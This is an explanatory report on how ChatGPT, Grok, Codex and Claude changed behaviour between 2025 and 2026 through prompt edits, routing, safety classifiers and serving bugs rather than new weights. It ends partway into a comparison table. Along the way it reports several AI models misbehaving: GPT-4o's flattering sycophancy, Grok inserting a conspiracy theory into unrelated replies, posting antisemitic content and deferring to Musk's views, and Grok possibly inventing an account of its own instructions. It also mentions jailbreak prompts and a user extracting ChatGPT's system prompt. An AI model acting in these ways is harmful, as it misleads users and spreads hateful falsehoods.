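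OpenAI had expected its April update to have only a subtle effect. In a May 2 post, it promised to communicate about future updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not," and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as it did for major launches. Later in the post, it said only that it would try to communicate subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. This weaker wording lets OpenAI judge which updates matter.

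### The release notes since May 2025

OpenAI has often kept the promise, even for minor changes. On May 12, 2025, ten days after making it, the company noted an edit to GPT-4o's system prompt to help the model call the image generator when users wanted a picture. On January 22, 2026, it announced that it had edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to give the model a new default personality. OpenAI said the aim was to make the model more conversational and better at adapting to context, but did not publish the new text.

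OpenAI's note of August 15, 2025, came closest to what the promise described. OpenAI explained that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved, and gave examples of the new phrases, such as "Good question." It also reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, the fault in the April update, compared with the previous personality.

Other changes reached users before OpenAI recorded them. On June 6, 2025, about a month after the promise, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. The release notes have no entry for the deployment, so users who read them learned of the snapshot only when OpenAI announced its withdrawal.

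OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 and recorded the change 25 days late. This case is less clear, because the company could argue that it had promised notice of updates to models and that this was a change to a setting. The distinction would have made little difference to a subscriber who was getting less thinking time under the same name. It would also be hard to reconcile with the May 2025 entry, where OpenAI listed a prompt edit as an improvement to GPT-4o.

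OpenAI has done less to keep its promise to explain known limitations. In June 2025, it warned that a voice update might slightly reduce audio quality and that the voice mode still occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements or background music. It also warned of longer responses with a search update that month. In its notes on updates to GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant between February and June 2026, OpenAI described improvements but listed no known limitations, though it did mention in the May note that the canvas writing feature would no longer work with GPT-5.5.

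Readers also have to check more than one page, because OpenAI keeps separate notes for its models and for ChatGPT as a product, and some changes appear in only one of them. The o4-mini withdrawal is only in the model notes. The June 24, 2026, update to GPT-5.5 Instant is only in the product notes, even though OpenAI called that model the most used in ChatGPT. The August 6 update to GPT-5.6 Sol is also missing from the model notes, even though they include a later entry from August 18.

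OpenAI can also edit old entries. The entry dated April 29, 2025, links to the company's longer explanation of the sycophancy problem, which was published on May 2, so OpenAI must have revised the entry later. Two 2025 entries in OpenAI's model notes also differ in wording between the August copy and an earlier copy from 2026. One edit removed a stray comma and the other fixed an awkward phrase. But the page does not mark revisions, so a reader without an old copy could not tell a grammatical correction from a change of substance.

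The notes are good evidence that OpenAI announced a particular change, but they don't establish that it made no others. Outsiders know about the o4-mini snapshot and the January reduction because OpenAI eventually disclosed both, and they can't use the notes to count changes the company never mentioned.

### Grok in February, May and July

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network. In early 2025, it drew attention for naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. In February those answers suddenly softened. xAI admitted that a change to the system prompt had shielded the two men, and blamed an employee who used to work at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

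xAI removed the instructions, but the old answers did not fully come back. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected that the company might have used further training or adjusted the probabilities of certain outputs. The article gives no figures for the tests, and different search results could also have altered the answers. When someone asked for more transparency about controls other than the prompt, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point."

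The next incident was much easier to notice. On May 14, Grok began responding to unrelated questions on X by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One person had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. When users objected, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, first documented the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it.

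Two days later, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to the statement quoted by IT-Online, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies and values. The person had bypassed the company's usual review of prompt changes. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that xAI did not identify them.

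The exact wording of the edit is uncertain. When users asked, Grok produced text instructing it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to bring it up even in response to unrelated queries. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warned that Grok was not a reliable source on this, since language models often make things up. The instruction would explain the replies about dogs and baseball well, but Grok could also have invented it to account for them.

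The full effects of the edit are also unclear. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated the number for political reasons. xAI had not said whether the edit was responsible. The Decoder considered it a possible side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly included an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. By May 21, Grok's answers on both subjects relied on mainstream academic sources. That timing fits the explanation but does not prove it, especially since the prompts xAI published after the incident also contained an instruction to be "extremely skeptical," according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

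xAI promised three safeguards after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. A team working around the clock would look for bad answers that automated systems had missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported.

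In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies. This time xAI blamed a system prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find that sentence, although xAI had told the public within the previous two months that it could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok."

Grok 4, a new model, had a separate problem that month. When users asked for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning and did not blame an employee's edit. It added a line to the prompt requiring that answers "stem from your independent analysis". As it had promised, xAI published the change on GitHub, where Willison could read exactly what was new.

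### What a published prompt can show

xAI was not the first large developer to publish its prompts, although Neowin described it that way. Willison had urged OpenAI to follow Anthropic's example on April 29, more than two weeks before xAI's announcement. TechYes named xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies whose prompts were public.

Anthropic lists successive versions of its core prompts on a web page, while xAI publishes the prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot on X in a GitHub repository. GitHub dates each revision and shows which lines changed, so readers do not have to compare whole documents.

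SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the files as templates. A template can contain blanks and conditions that software resolves when a message arrives. The text the model receives may therefore depend on the user, the date or the feature in use, and someone reading the file sees only the rules for assembling it.

Publishing system prompts still has benefits. A reader can find an objectionable instruction, see when the company added it and ask for its removal. Researchers who notice a change in behavior can check whether the prompt changed at the same time. Users also don't need to trick the model into reciting its instructions, as elder_plinius had to do with ChatGPT. In its note about the GPT-5.2 personality, OpenAI told users that a prompt had changed, but they could not examine the wording for side effects.

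Publishing a prompt is less useful when a change in behavior has a cause outside the prompt. If OpenAI had published ChatGPT's prompts in April 2025, readers would have seen the line about matching the user's vibe and its replacement, but nothing about the thumbs-up signal. The same problem applies to Grok's softened answers about Musk and Trump, because xAI could restore the old prompt without restoring the old behavior.

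Publication also does not show that the published text is the text in use. In July 2025 the two differed, perhaps only because xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand and failed to copy this one. Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would prevent such an oversight, but the public would still have to trust that they covered every prompt, including one an employee had changed without permission.

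Users can try to check whether a company is using its published prompt by asking the model to recite its instructions. A long word-for-word match is some evidence that it is, since a model is unlikely to produce the same text by chance. The evidence is weaker if the model can search the web, because it could have copied the passage from GitHub. If the recited text differs, the company may be using another prompt or the model may have made a mistake. In the GPT-4o case, McLaughlin's statement helped confirm that the prompt had changed, and in July 2025 the missing sentence became known because xAI quoted it.

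## August 2025 to February 2026: automatic routing in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI changed GPT-4o by retraining it, and xAI changed Grok by editing its prompt. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT. The router let OpenAI change the answers people got under one name without changing any model's weights or instructions. At first it chose a model based on how difficult the question was. Later OpenAI also used routing to send emotional messages and requests that looked like hacking to a different model from the one the user had chosen.

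### How GPT-5's router worked

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a fast model, gpt-5-main, which answered most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. Each had a smaller "mini" version. OpenAI presented gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, both of which ChatGPT users had previously picked by name. API customers could request the reasoning model directly, while free ChatGPT users were offered only "GPT-5."

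OpenAI wanted to spare users from choosing a model. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess." *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) points out that many users had stayed with the default, GPT-4o, and missed a year of progress.

The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request from the user, such as OpenAI's example, "think hard about this." If the tenant had added those words to the question about keeping a dog, the router would have been more likely to pick gpt-5-thinking, which might have worked through the lease more carefully.

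OpenAI trained the router continuously on real use, with signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and whether answers were correct. If a user gets a quick answer and then switches to the reasoning model, for example, that is evidence that the router chose badly. The system card does not specify how much each signal counts. The preference signal deserves some caution after the GPT-4o episode, because a router can learn to send certain questions to whichever model people like better, even though it cannot make a model more flattering.

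When users reached a usage limit, the mini models took over. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly without web access. Its mini version answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and apparently declined the remaining 52%.

OpenAI handled limits differently in Codex. In late 2025, it introduced a smaller Codex model, which the tool offered to users once they had used 90% of their five-hour allowance. They could switch to the smaller model and work for longer, or stay with the larger one until the allowance ran out.

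### What a router update changes

Suppose the router sends a share r of messages to gpt-5-thinking and the rest to gpt-5-main. If the two models score A_thinking and A_main on some test, the average across all messages is

A = (1 − r)A_main + rA_thinking.

The first two columns of figures below come from the system card. The last two show the formula's results for invented values of r. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

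| Measure | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking | Average if r = 10% | Average if r = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on SimpleQA | 46% | 55% | 46.9% | 49.6% |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 47% | 40% | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| Unsafe replies to jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Raising r from 10% to 40% would remove about 30% of the unsafe replies without changing either model, and lowering it back to 10% would reverse the effect. This calculation assumes that the router picks messages at random. A good router would send gpt-5-thinking the questions where it helps most, so two versions of the router could produce different averages with the same r.

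Predicting ChatGPT's behavior from the card's scores therefore also requires knowing how the router was directing requests at the time. Because the router is trained continuously, its changes have no natural release date to announce, which makes them harder to follow than a model update.

Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that this arrangement lets a company upgrade one part of the system at a time, without disrupting the rest or paying to retrain a single giant model. For someone comparing results from different months, however, it means that more parts can change on separate schedules. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in the card, noting that its comparison scores for live models such as o3 came from their latest versions and could differ slightly from the scores it had published at launch.

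OpenAI intended to merge GPT-5's models into one "in the near future." In October 2026, the name "GPT-6" in ChatGPT still covered several.

### The launch and the return of GPT-4o

The router, which Altman called the "autoswitcher", was out of service for part of its first day, August 7. Altman wrote the next day, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He did not say which model had answered in the meantime, but presumably the fast model took questions meant for the reasoning model. The models had not changed, so a developer testing gpt-5-thinking through the API would probably have found nothing wrong.

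Altman also announced that OpenAI was adjusting the router's "decision boundary," which determines which model receives each message. GPT-5 had therefore changed twice within two days of its release, once by accident and once deliberately, without new weights either time. Altman disclosed both changes and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that he also promised more access to reasoning.

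Some people blamed the router for problems they could not trace. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman he suspected that it sometimes split one query between models and combined replies that contradicted each other. He said this could not be confirmed from outside OpenAI.

Users were angrier about the loss of older models. As GPT-5 reached each ChatGPT account, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, o3 and several others with no transition period, though API customers kept access to them. In ChatGPT, old GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5, and old o3 conversations opened in GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI listed these replacements in its release notes, but the change still surprised Willison, who follows the company closely. He quoted a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o for creative work and roleplay and found GPT-5 different enough to interfere with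 both.

Within a day, on August 8, Altman announced that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and by August 12 all paying users could select it. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in its release notes on January 29, 2026, and removed the model from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. That was more notice than OpenAI gave in August, but less than the 90 days it gave o3's remaining users later in 2026.

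Also on August 12, OpenAI added a menu to ChatGPT with three modes for GPT-5. "Auto" kept the router, while "Fast" and "Thinking" let users bypass it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, users could also see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button. Altman had promised this kind of per-response notice, but users had to know where to look and could see it only after they had the answer.

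### More reasoning, then less

According to figures Altman released shortly after the launch, the share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). These increases are evidence against some users' suspicion that OpenAI had built the router to steer costly requests toward cheap models.

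An average can obscure losses for some users. Subscribers who had chosen o3 for most of their questions initially had a much smaller reasoning quota, so they could have received less reasoning than before while millions of people who had never opened the model menu received more. OpenAI later raised the limit for Plus subscribers to 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week.

More reasoning is expensive. OpenAI has not published the cost of each kind of answer, but suppose a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one. If a fast answer costs 1 and reasoning models handle a share r of requests, the average cost is

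C = (1 − r) × 1 + r × 10 = 1 + 9r.

At 1% the average request costs 1.09, and at 7% it costs 1.63, about 50% more. For Plus subscribers, the move from 7% to 24% would nearly double the cost, from 1.63 to 3.16. A smaller price gap would shrink these increases, but a few extra percentage points of reasoning can still add a lot to the costs of a company with hundreds of millions of users.

On December 11, 2025, ChatGPT stopped switching automatically to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, OpenAI's low-cost plan. GPT-5.2 Instant became their default, and they had to select Thinking themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

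OpenAI said in its release note that it made the change "to maximize choice." The company also said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also cited another outlet's report, based on an unnamed source, that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning could take minutes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a way to save money and predicted that many people would not notice it.

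These explanations are compatible. People who dislike waiting may use the app less, and under the assumed prices a return from 7% to 1% would cut the average cost of a request by a third. OpenAI did not mention cost in its note, so it is unclear how much cost mattered.

The Decoder described the removal of automatic reasoning as quiet, but OpenAI had announced it at the end of the GPT-5.2 release note, where few free users were likely to look. If answers became faster and shallower that week, even an attentive user would have struggled to tell whether the new model or the loss of automatic reasoning was the cause, because both changes came on the same day.

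### Emotional messages to GPT-4o

OpenAI also used the router for safety. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected." OpenAI explained that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

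Later that month, subscribers complained that ChatGPT was moving them away from GPT-4o and other models they had chosen. On September 27, a user posted evidence on X that some messages were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The evidence came from ChatGPT's telemetry, technical data about each exchange that the app does not normally display.

The following day, Lex (2025) published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which examined 48 exchanges with GPT-5. In some, one telemetry field showed that the automatic switcher had taken over, and another listed gpt-5-chat-safety as the model that replied. The messages that triggered a switch included one expressing mild pleasure to "Nexus," Lex's name for the chatbot's persona, and one asking how Nexus's view differed from the language model's. Lex also found that "Distil that last reply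 for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model.

The telemetry is good evidence that a different model replied, because OpenAI's own system supplied the model's name, but it is weaker evidence of the cause. Lex's paired messages differed in both the praise and the use of a name, and they may have followed different conversations. Sending each version many times from the same starting point would have been a firmer test, though Lex called the evidence "irrefutable." The exchanges came from one user with an established persona, so they cannot show how often ordinary users were affected. Lex tested GPT-5, while many of the complaints were about GPT-4o.

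The Decoder reported that other users had gotten similar results. Users had apparently also found a second hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which answered requests that might involve something illegal.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on September 28 that OpenAI had begun testing a safety router, in a statement that Willison (2025) preserved. He was responding to "the strong reactions to 4o responses." When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics," ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects. Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message. Turley said the aim was always to give answers in line with the Model Spec, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

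Critics contrasted Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" with the "acute distress" of the earlier announcement. Lex considered the announcement a justification after the fact. That goes too far, since OpenAI had published its plan nearly four weeks before the complaints and had given acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation. Still, few readers would have guessed that a cheerful remark to a persona might qualify. The announcement also gave no start date and did not promise to mark the affected answers.

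Paying customers objected most to losing the choice of model they thought they had paid for. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the routing off, and quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater."

The safety case for automatic routing starts with GPT-4o's record. An earlier version had validated harmful emotions in April, and OpenAI had admitted over the summer that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. People in a crisis are unlikely to choose a more careful model themselves, so a safeguard that relied on their choice would miss many of them. Needlessly routing a friendly message may produce an annoyingly cool reply, but that is less serious than giving a suicidal person a bad reply that could contribute to their death.

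OpenAI later reported that undesired responses in three areas (severe mental health symptoms, self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI) fell by 65% to 80%, according to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. OpenAI had also updated the default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks, so the figures do not show how much of the reduction came from routing.

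These arguments support overriding a user's choice of model, but they don't explain why OpenAI disclosed the switch only to users who asked. A prominent notice might make someone in distress feel judged, but Turley did not give that as a reason, and a small label beside the answer would carry less risk.

On October 3, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant when users had selected Auto or a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o. It had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to distress, and said the model now handled such messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking and replied faster. The same sensitive message, sent with GPT-4o selected, could therefore have reached a reasoning model in September and GPT-5 Instant in October.

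Since the October change, OpenAI had already been sending most distressed messages to an Instant model. In December, a newer Instant model, which OpenAI said scored better on safety tests, became the free default. This weakens a criticism of the December rollback by The Decoder and Gizmodo, which both noted that free users would lose the routing of distressed messages to better-suited models.

### Asking the model which model it is

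OpenAI's October note repeated Turley's suggestion to ask ChatGPT which model is active. But a language model cannot inspect its own weights, so it can give its name only if it learned the name in training or if the app includes it in the text the model receives.

If ChatGPT inserts the right name into every prompt, the model will probably repeat it. Turley did not say whether ChatGPT did this. A model that relies on its training could instead give the name of a predecessor or a name common in its training data. Grok's accounts of its own instructions in May 2025 were uncertain for a similar reason.

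Because each message is routed separately, asking the model its name may not reveal which model wrote the previous reply. Suppose the tenant tells GPT-4o that fear of eviction is keeping them awake, and the router passes the message to GPT-5. The tenant finds the reply oddly formal and asks, "Which model are you?" The question isn't emotional, so the router leaves it with GPT-4o, which correctly replies "GPT-4o." The tenant then wrongly concludes that GPT-4o also wrote the formal reply.

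Turley's statement would still be accurate, because ChatGPT named the model that was active when the tenant asked. But if the router sent one in five such questions to GPT-5, and both models always named themselves correctly, four in five users in the tenant's position would draw the wrong conclusion.

Users could also make the opposite mistake. Lex found that a question about the model's persona could itself trigger the safety router. A user who had been talking only to GPT-4o might then ask about its identity, reach another model and wrongly suspect that the earlier answers had also come from that model.

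A model would need a record from the app to identify which model wrote the previous reply, and the app could show users that record directly. The label under the Regenerate button and the telemetry fields are stronger evidence than a model's description of itself because they belong to a particular answer. They still come from OpenAI, so they would not reveal deliberate mislabeling by the company.

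When ChatGPT names its own model, the answer is most useful if it differs from the one selected in the menu. If a user has selected GPT-4o and ChatGPT claims to be GPT-5, the user has a reason to check the label, but a claim to be GPT-4o is very little evidence of which model wrote the previous message.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the cyber-risk flags

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. In the system card, OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, so it activated additional safeguards.

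The same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced that classifiers would monitor requests for signs of suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged that intent is hard to judge, since a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer who plans to fix them or from an attacker. It created a program through which people could gain trusted access for legitimate security work, and warned that developers doing such work "may be impacted" while it adjusted the classifiers. The warning did not say explicitly that a different model might answer their requests.

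On February 12, a subscriber who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The slowness was poor evidence that the model had been switched, because another user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* had estimated that GPT-5.3-Codex was three times slower than its predecessor, and suspected heavy demand.

The subscriber turned on Codex's detailed logs and published an entry in a Hacker News post, *Ask HN* (2026). The entry, logged at 20:41 UTC that evening, recorded a completed response whose model field contained gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, the identifier of a GPT-5.2 snapshot.

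That field was part of the record for one specific response, unlike a chatbot's reply about its own identity. A log line copied into a forum post could be fabricated, but this one is consistent with OpenAI's own explanation. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user posted a passage apparently copied from the company. It told people how to verify their identity and regain access to the model, and said that OpenAI planned to add notifications throughout Codex "to make users aware that they are being rerouted." OpenAI was therefore deliberately rerouting requests before it had a notice in place for everyone affected.

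Some of the flags were mistakes. OpenAI had expected some misjudgments while it calibrated the classifiers, but one user reported that an OpenAI bug had also wrongly flagged people for cyber abuse, and that the company appeared to have fixed it. The subscriber who posted the log later wrote that the switching had returned even after verification. The safeguard and the bug may have affected the same users, and the log could show only that GPT-5.2 had answered, not why.

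Unlike refusal, rerouting still gives an answer to a programmer whom the classifier flags by mistake. But the programmer may accept weaker code, or blame GPT-5.3-Codex for GPT-5.2's errors. In the API, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, flagged requests can instead return an error with the code cyber_policy, and the customer may temporarily lose access to the model. The error makes it clear that the requested model did not answer, but a false flag can stop the customer's software altogether. If the customer has not given OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, its whole organization may lose access.

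*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how, by the end of April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, and the model field still recorded the switch. Developers were still reporting dozens of false flags on GitHub. After repeated flags, OpenAI could also send all of a user's requests, including harmless ones, to GPT-5.2 until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction ended.

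OpenAI gave users more control over model switching with GPT-5.6 in mid-2026. When a request needs further safety checks, Codex displays a message and may offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control," a promise about the retry option, not all routing. Users who decline the retry wait for the check to finish, then get either an answer from the model they chose or a message that Codex can't show the content.

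## August 2025 to April 2026: how Claude got worse without new weights

Claude got worse in two episodes, neither of which involved new weights. In August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests to the wrong servers by mistake, and within three weeks two more faults were making some of Claude's answers worse. In March and April 2026, Claude Code, the company's programming tool, got worse because of changes to the tool itself. Anthropic published a technical postmortem after each episode.

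### Misrouted requests

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault appeared on August 5. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming feature that would let Claude Sonnet 4 take in a million tokens at once, and its routing software sent about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to them. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more there. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted and got a degraded answer. Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long texts did worse on short ones.

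Customers who bought the same model through cloud companies were much less affected. The fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky," meaning that the server that handled a request would probably handle the follow-up messages too. Suppose 16% of requests go wrong and a conversation has 20 messages. If the router picked a server afresh each time, 97% of conversations would contain at least one bad answer, and the average conversation would contain about three. With perfectly sticky routing, every answer would be bad in 16% of conversations and none would be bad in the rest. A programmer could therefore get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed no problem.

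A second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its Google TPUs, one of three kinds of chip it uses to run Claude. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

### The missing token

The third fault was in the software that picks each token. Before drawing a token at random, this software keeps only the most likely candidates, adding them until their probabilities reach a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. This method is called top-p sampling. Anthropic splits each model across dozens of chips, which makes it slow to rank every candidate exactly, so it used a faster method called approximate top-k. Any errors were supposed to fall among the least likely tokens, but in some conditions the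 method dropped the most likely one.

Suppose Claude is explaining a tenant's lease and has written "The landlord may". The next word is "consent" with probability 90%, "agree" with 6% and "refuse" with 4%. If "consent" disappears from the list of candidates, the software rescales the other two, and "refuse" rises from 4% to 40%. The weights still produced the right probabilities, but four in ten answers now mean nearly the opposite of what they should.

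Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024, when the most probable token was sometimes dropped at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose it. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers first added a workaround, then on August 26, 2025, deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method.

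The fault depended on how many requests the chips were processing together and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems that fitted the pattern. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change for that model too, as a precaution.

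Anthropic then switched to exact ranking, which was slightly less efficient. The change could slightly alter which unlikely tokens were kept, and Anthropic noted that a few customers might benefit from retuning their top-p setting. Pinning a snapshot did not protect API customers from any of this, because the faults were in the software around the weights.

On September 9, Anthropic reported on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests since August 5 and had worsened from August 29. The 16% and 30% figures came out eight days later. The notice may have been accurate as an average over the month, but a user whose requests kept going to a bad server would have learned little from it.

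### The lower effort setting

Opus 4.6 was released in Claude Code in February 2026 with reasoning effort set to high. Some users complained that it reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used up their allowances. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4.

Nolan (2026) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Anthropic had "quietly made" this change. The article also reported the company's reply that it had listed the change in its changelog and shown a pop-up in Claude Code. Anthropic did list the change in its release notes, which said that Opus 4.6 now defaulted to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers, called this "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness," and explained how to change it. Boris Cherny,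 the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News as bcherny that the pop-up had let users opt out, and that Claude Code also displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it.

Anthropic therefore did not change the default in Claude Code quietly, although the notice did not reach everyone. One user replied to Cherny that they had learned of the new default only after the quality "nosedived," and had lost perhaps a day's work. The release note also omitted Sonnet 4.6, which the postmortem lists as affected. According to Nolan, Pro subscribers who used Claude's desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for general office work, could not change the default.

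After complaints, Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium, perhaps because they were satisfied with it or never looked. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and said it was reversed on April 7. However, according to its changelog, high effort returned that day for API-key, cloud-platform, Team and Enterprise users. The list omits Pro and Max subscribers, and Anthropic did not record their return to high effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until the release notes of April 22. If the notes are right, individual subscribers waited 15 days longer than companies did.

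A medium default is not a fault in itself. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists medium as the API default for that later model. Customers who start at medium don't experience a drop from an earlier, higher setting.

### The deleted reasoning

Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation with each message, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches the processed text to avoid processing it again each time, but clears the cache when a session has been idle for a while. It must then process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. Cherny gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, for which this could use up a significant part of a Pro subscriber's allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

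On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning when a user came back after more than an hour. The program was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn of the session, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning. If Claude had earlier decided to leave a function alone because another program depended on it, it could lose that reason and might rewrite the function.

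The change was meant to save users' allowances, but the repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits unusually fast.

Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, but its changelog for that day lists dozens of other repairs and not this one. The March 26 entries do not mention the deletion of old reasoning, though they do mention a related feature, a prompt that encouraged users returning after 75 minutes or more to clear their conversations. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code's technical staff, said on April 11 that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims of decline. That may have been true, but the company had fixed a serious fault the day before and did not tell users about it until April 23.

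### The 25-word limit

Opus 4.7 came out on April 16. It tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. (A tool call is a step such as reading a file or running a program.) Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm.

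While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the length limits in place. Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20. It did not name the test or say whether the 3% was relative or in percentage points.

The changelog entries for April 16 list a new effort level and many smaller features, but not the length limits. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that a company that has published benchmark results should at least tell users when it changes the system prompt.

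InfoQ also wrote that a Reddit user had confirmed that brevity instructions remained after the reversal. The user's quotations include "short and concise" but neither of the two word limits, so they do not contradict Anthropic. They suggest that the company removed one request for brevity and left others in place.

### The six changes compared

| Change | Start | Reversal or repair | Models affected | Kind of change |
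|---|---|---|---|---|
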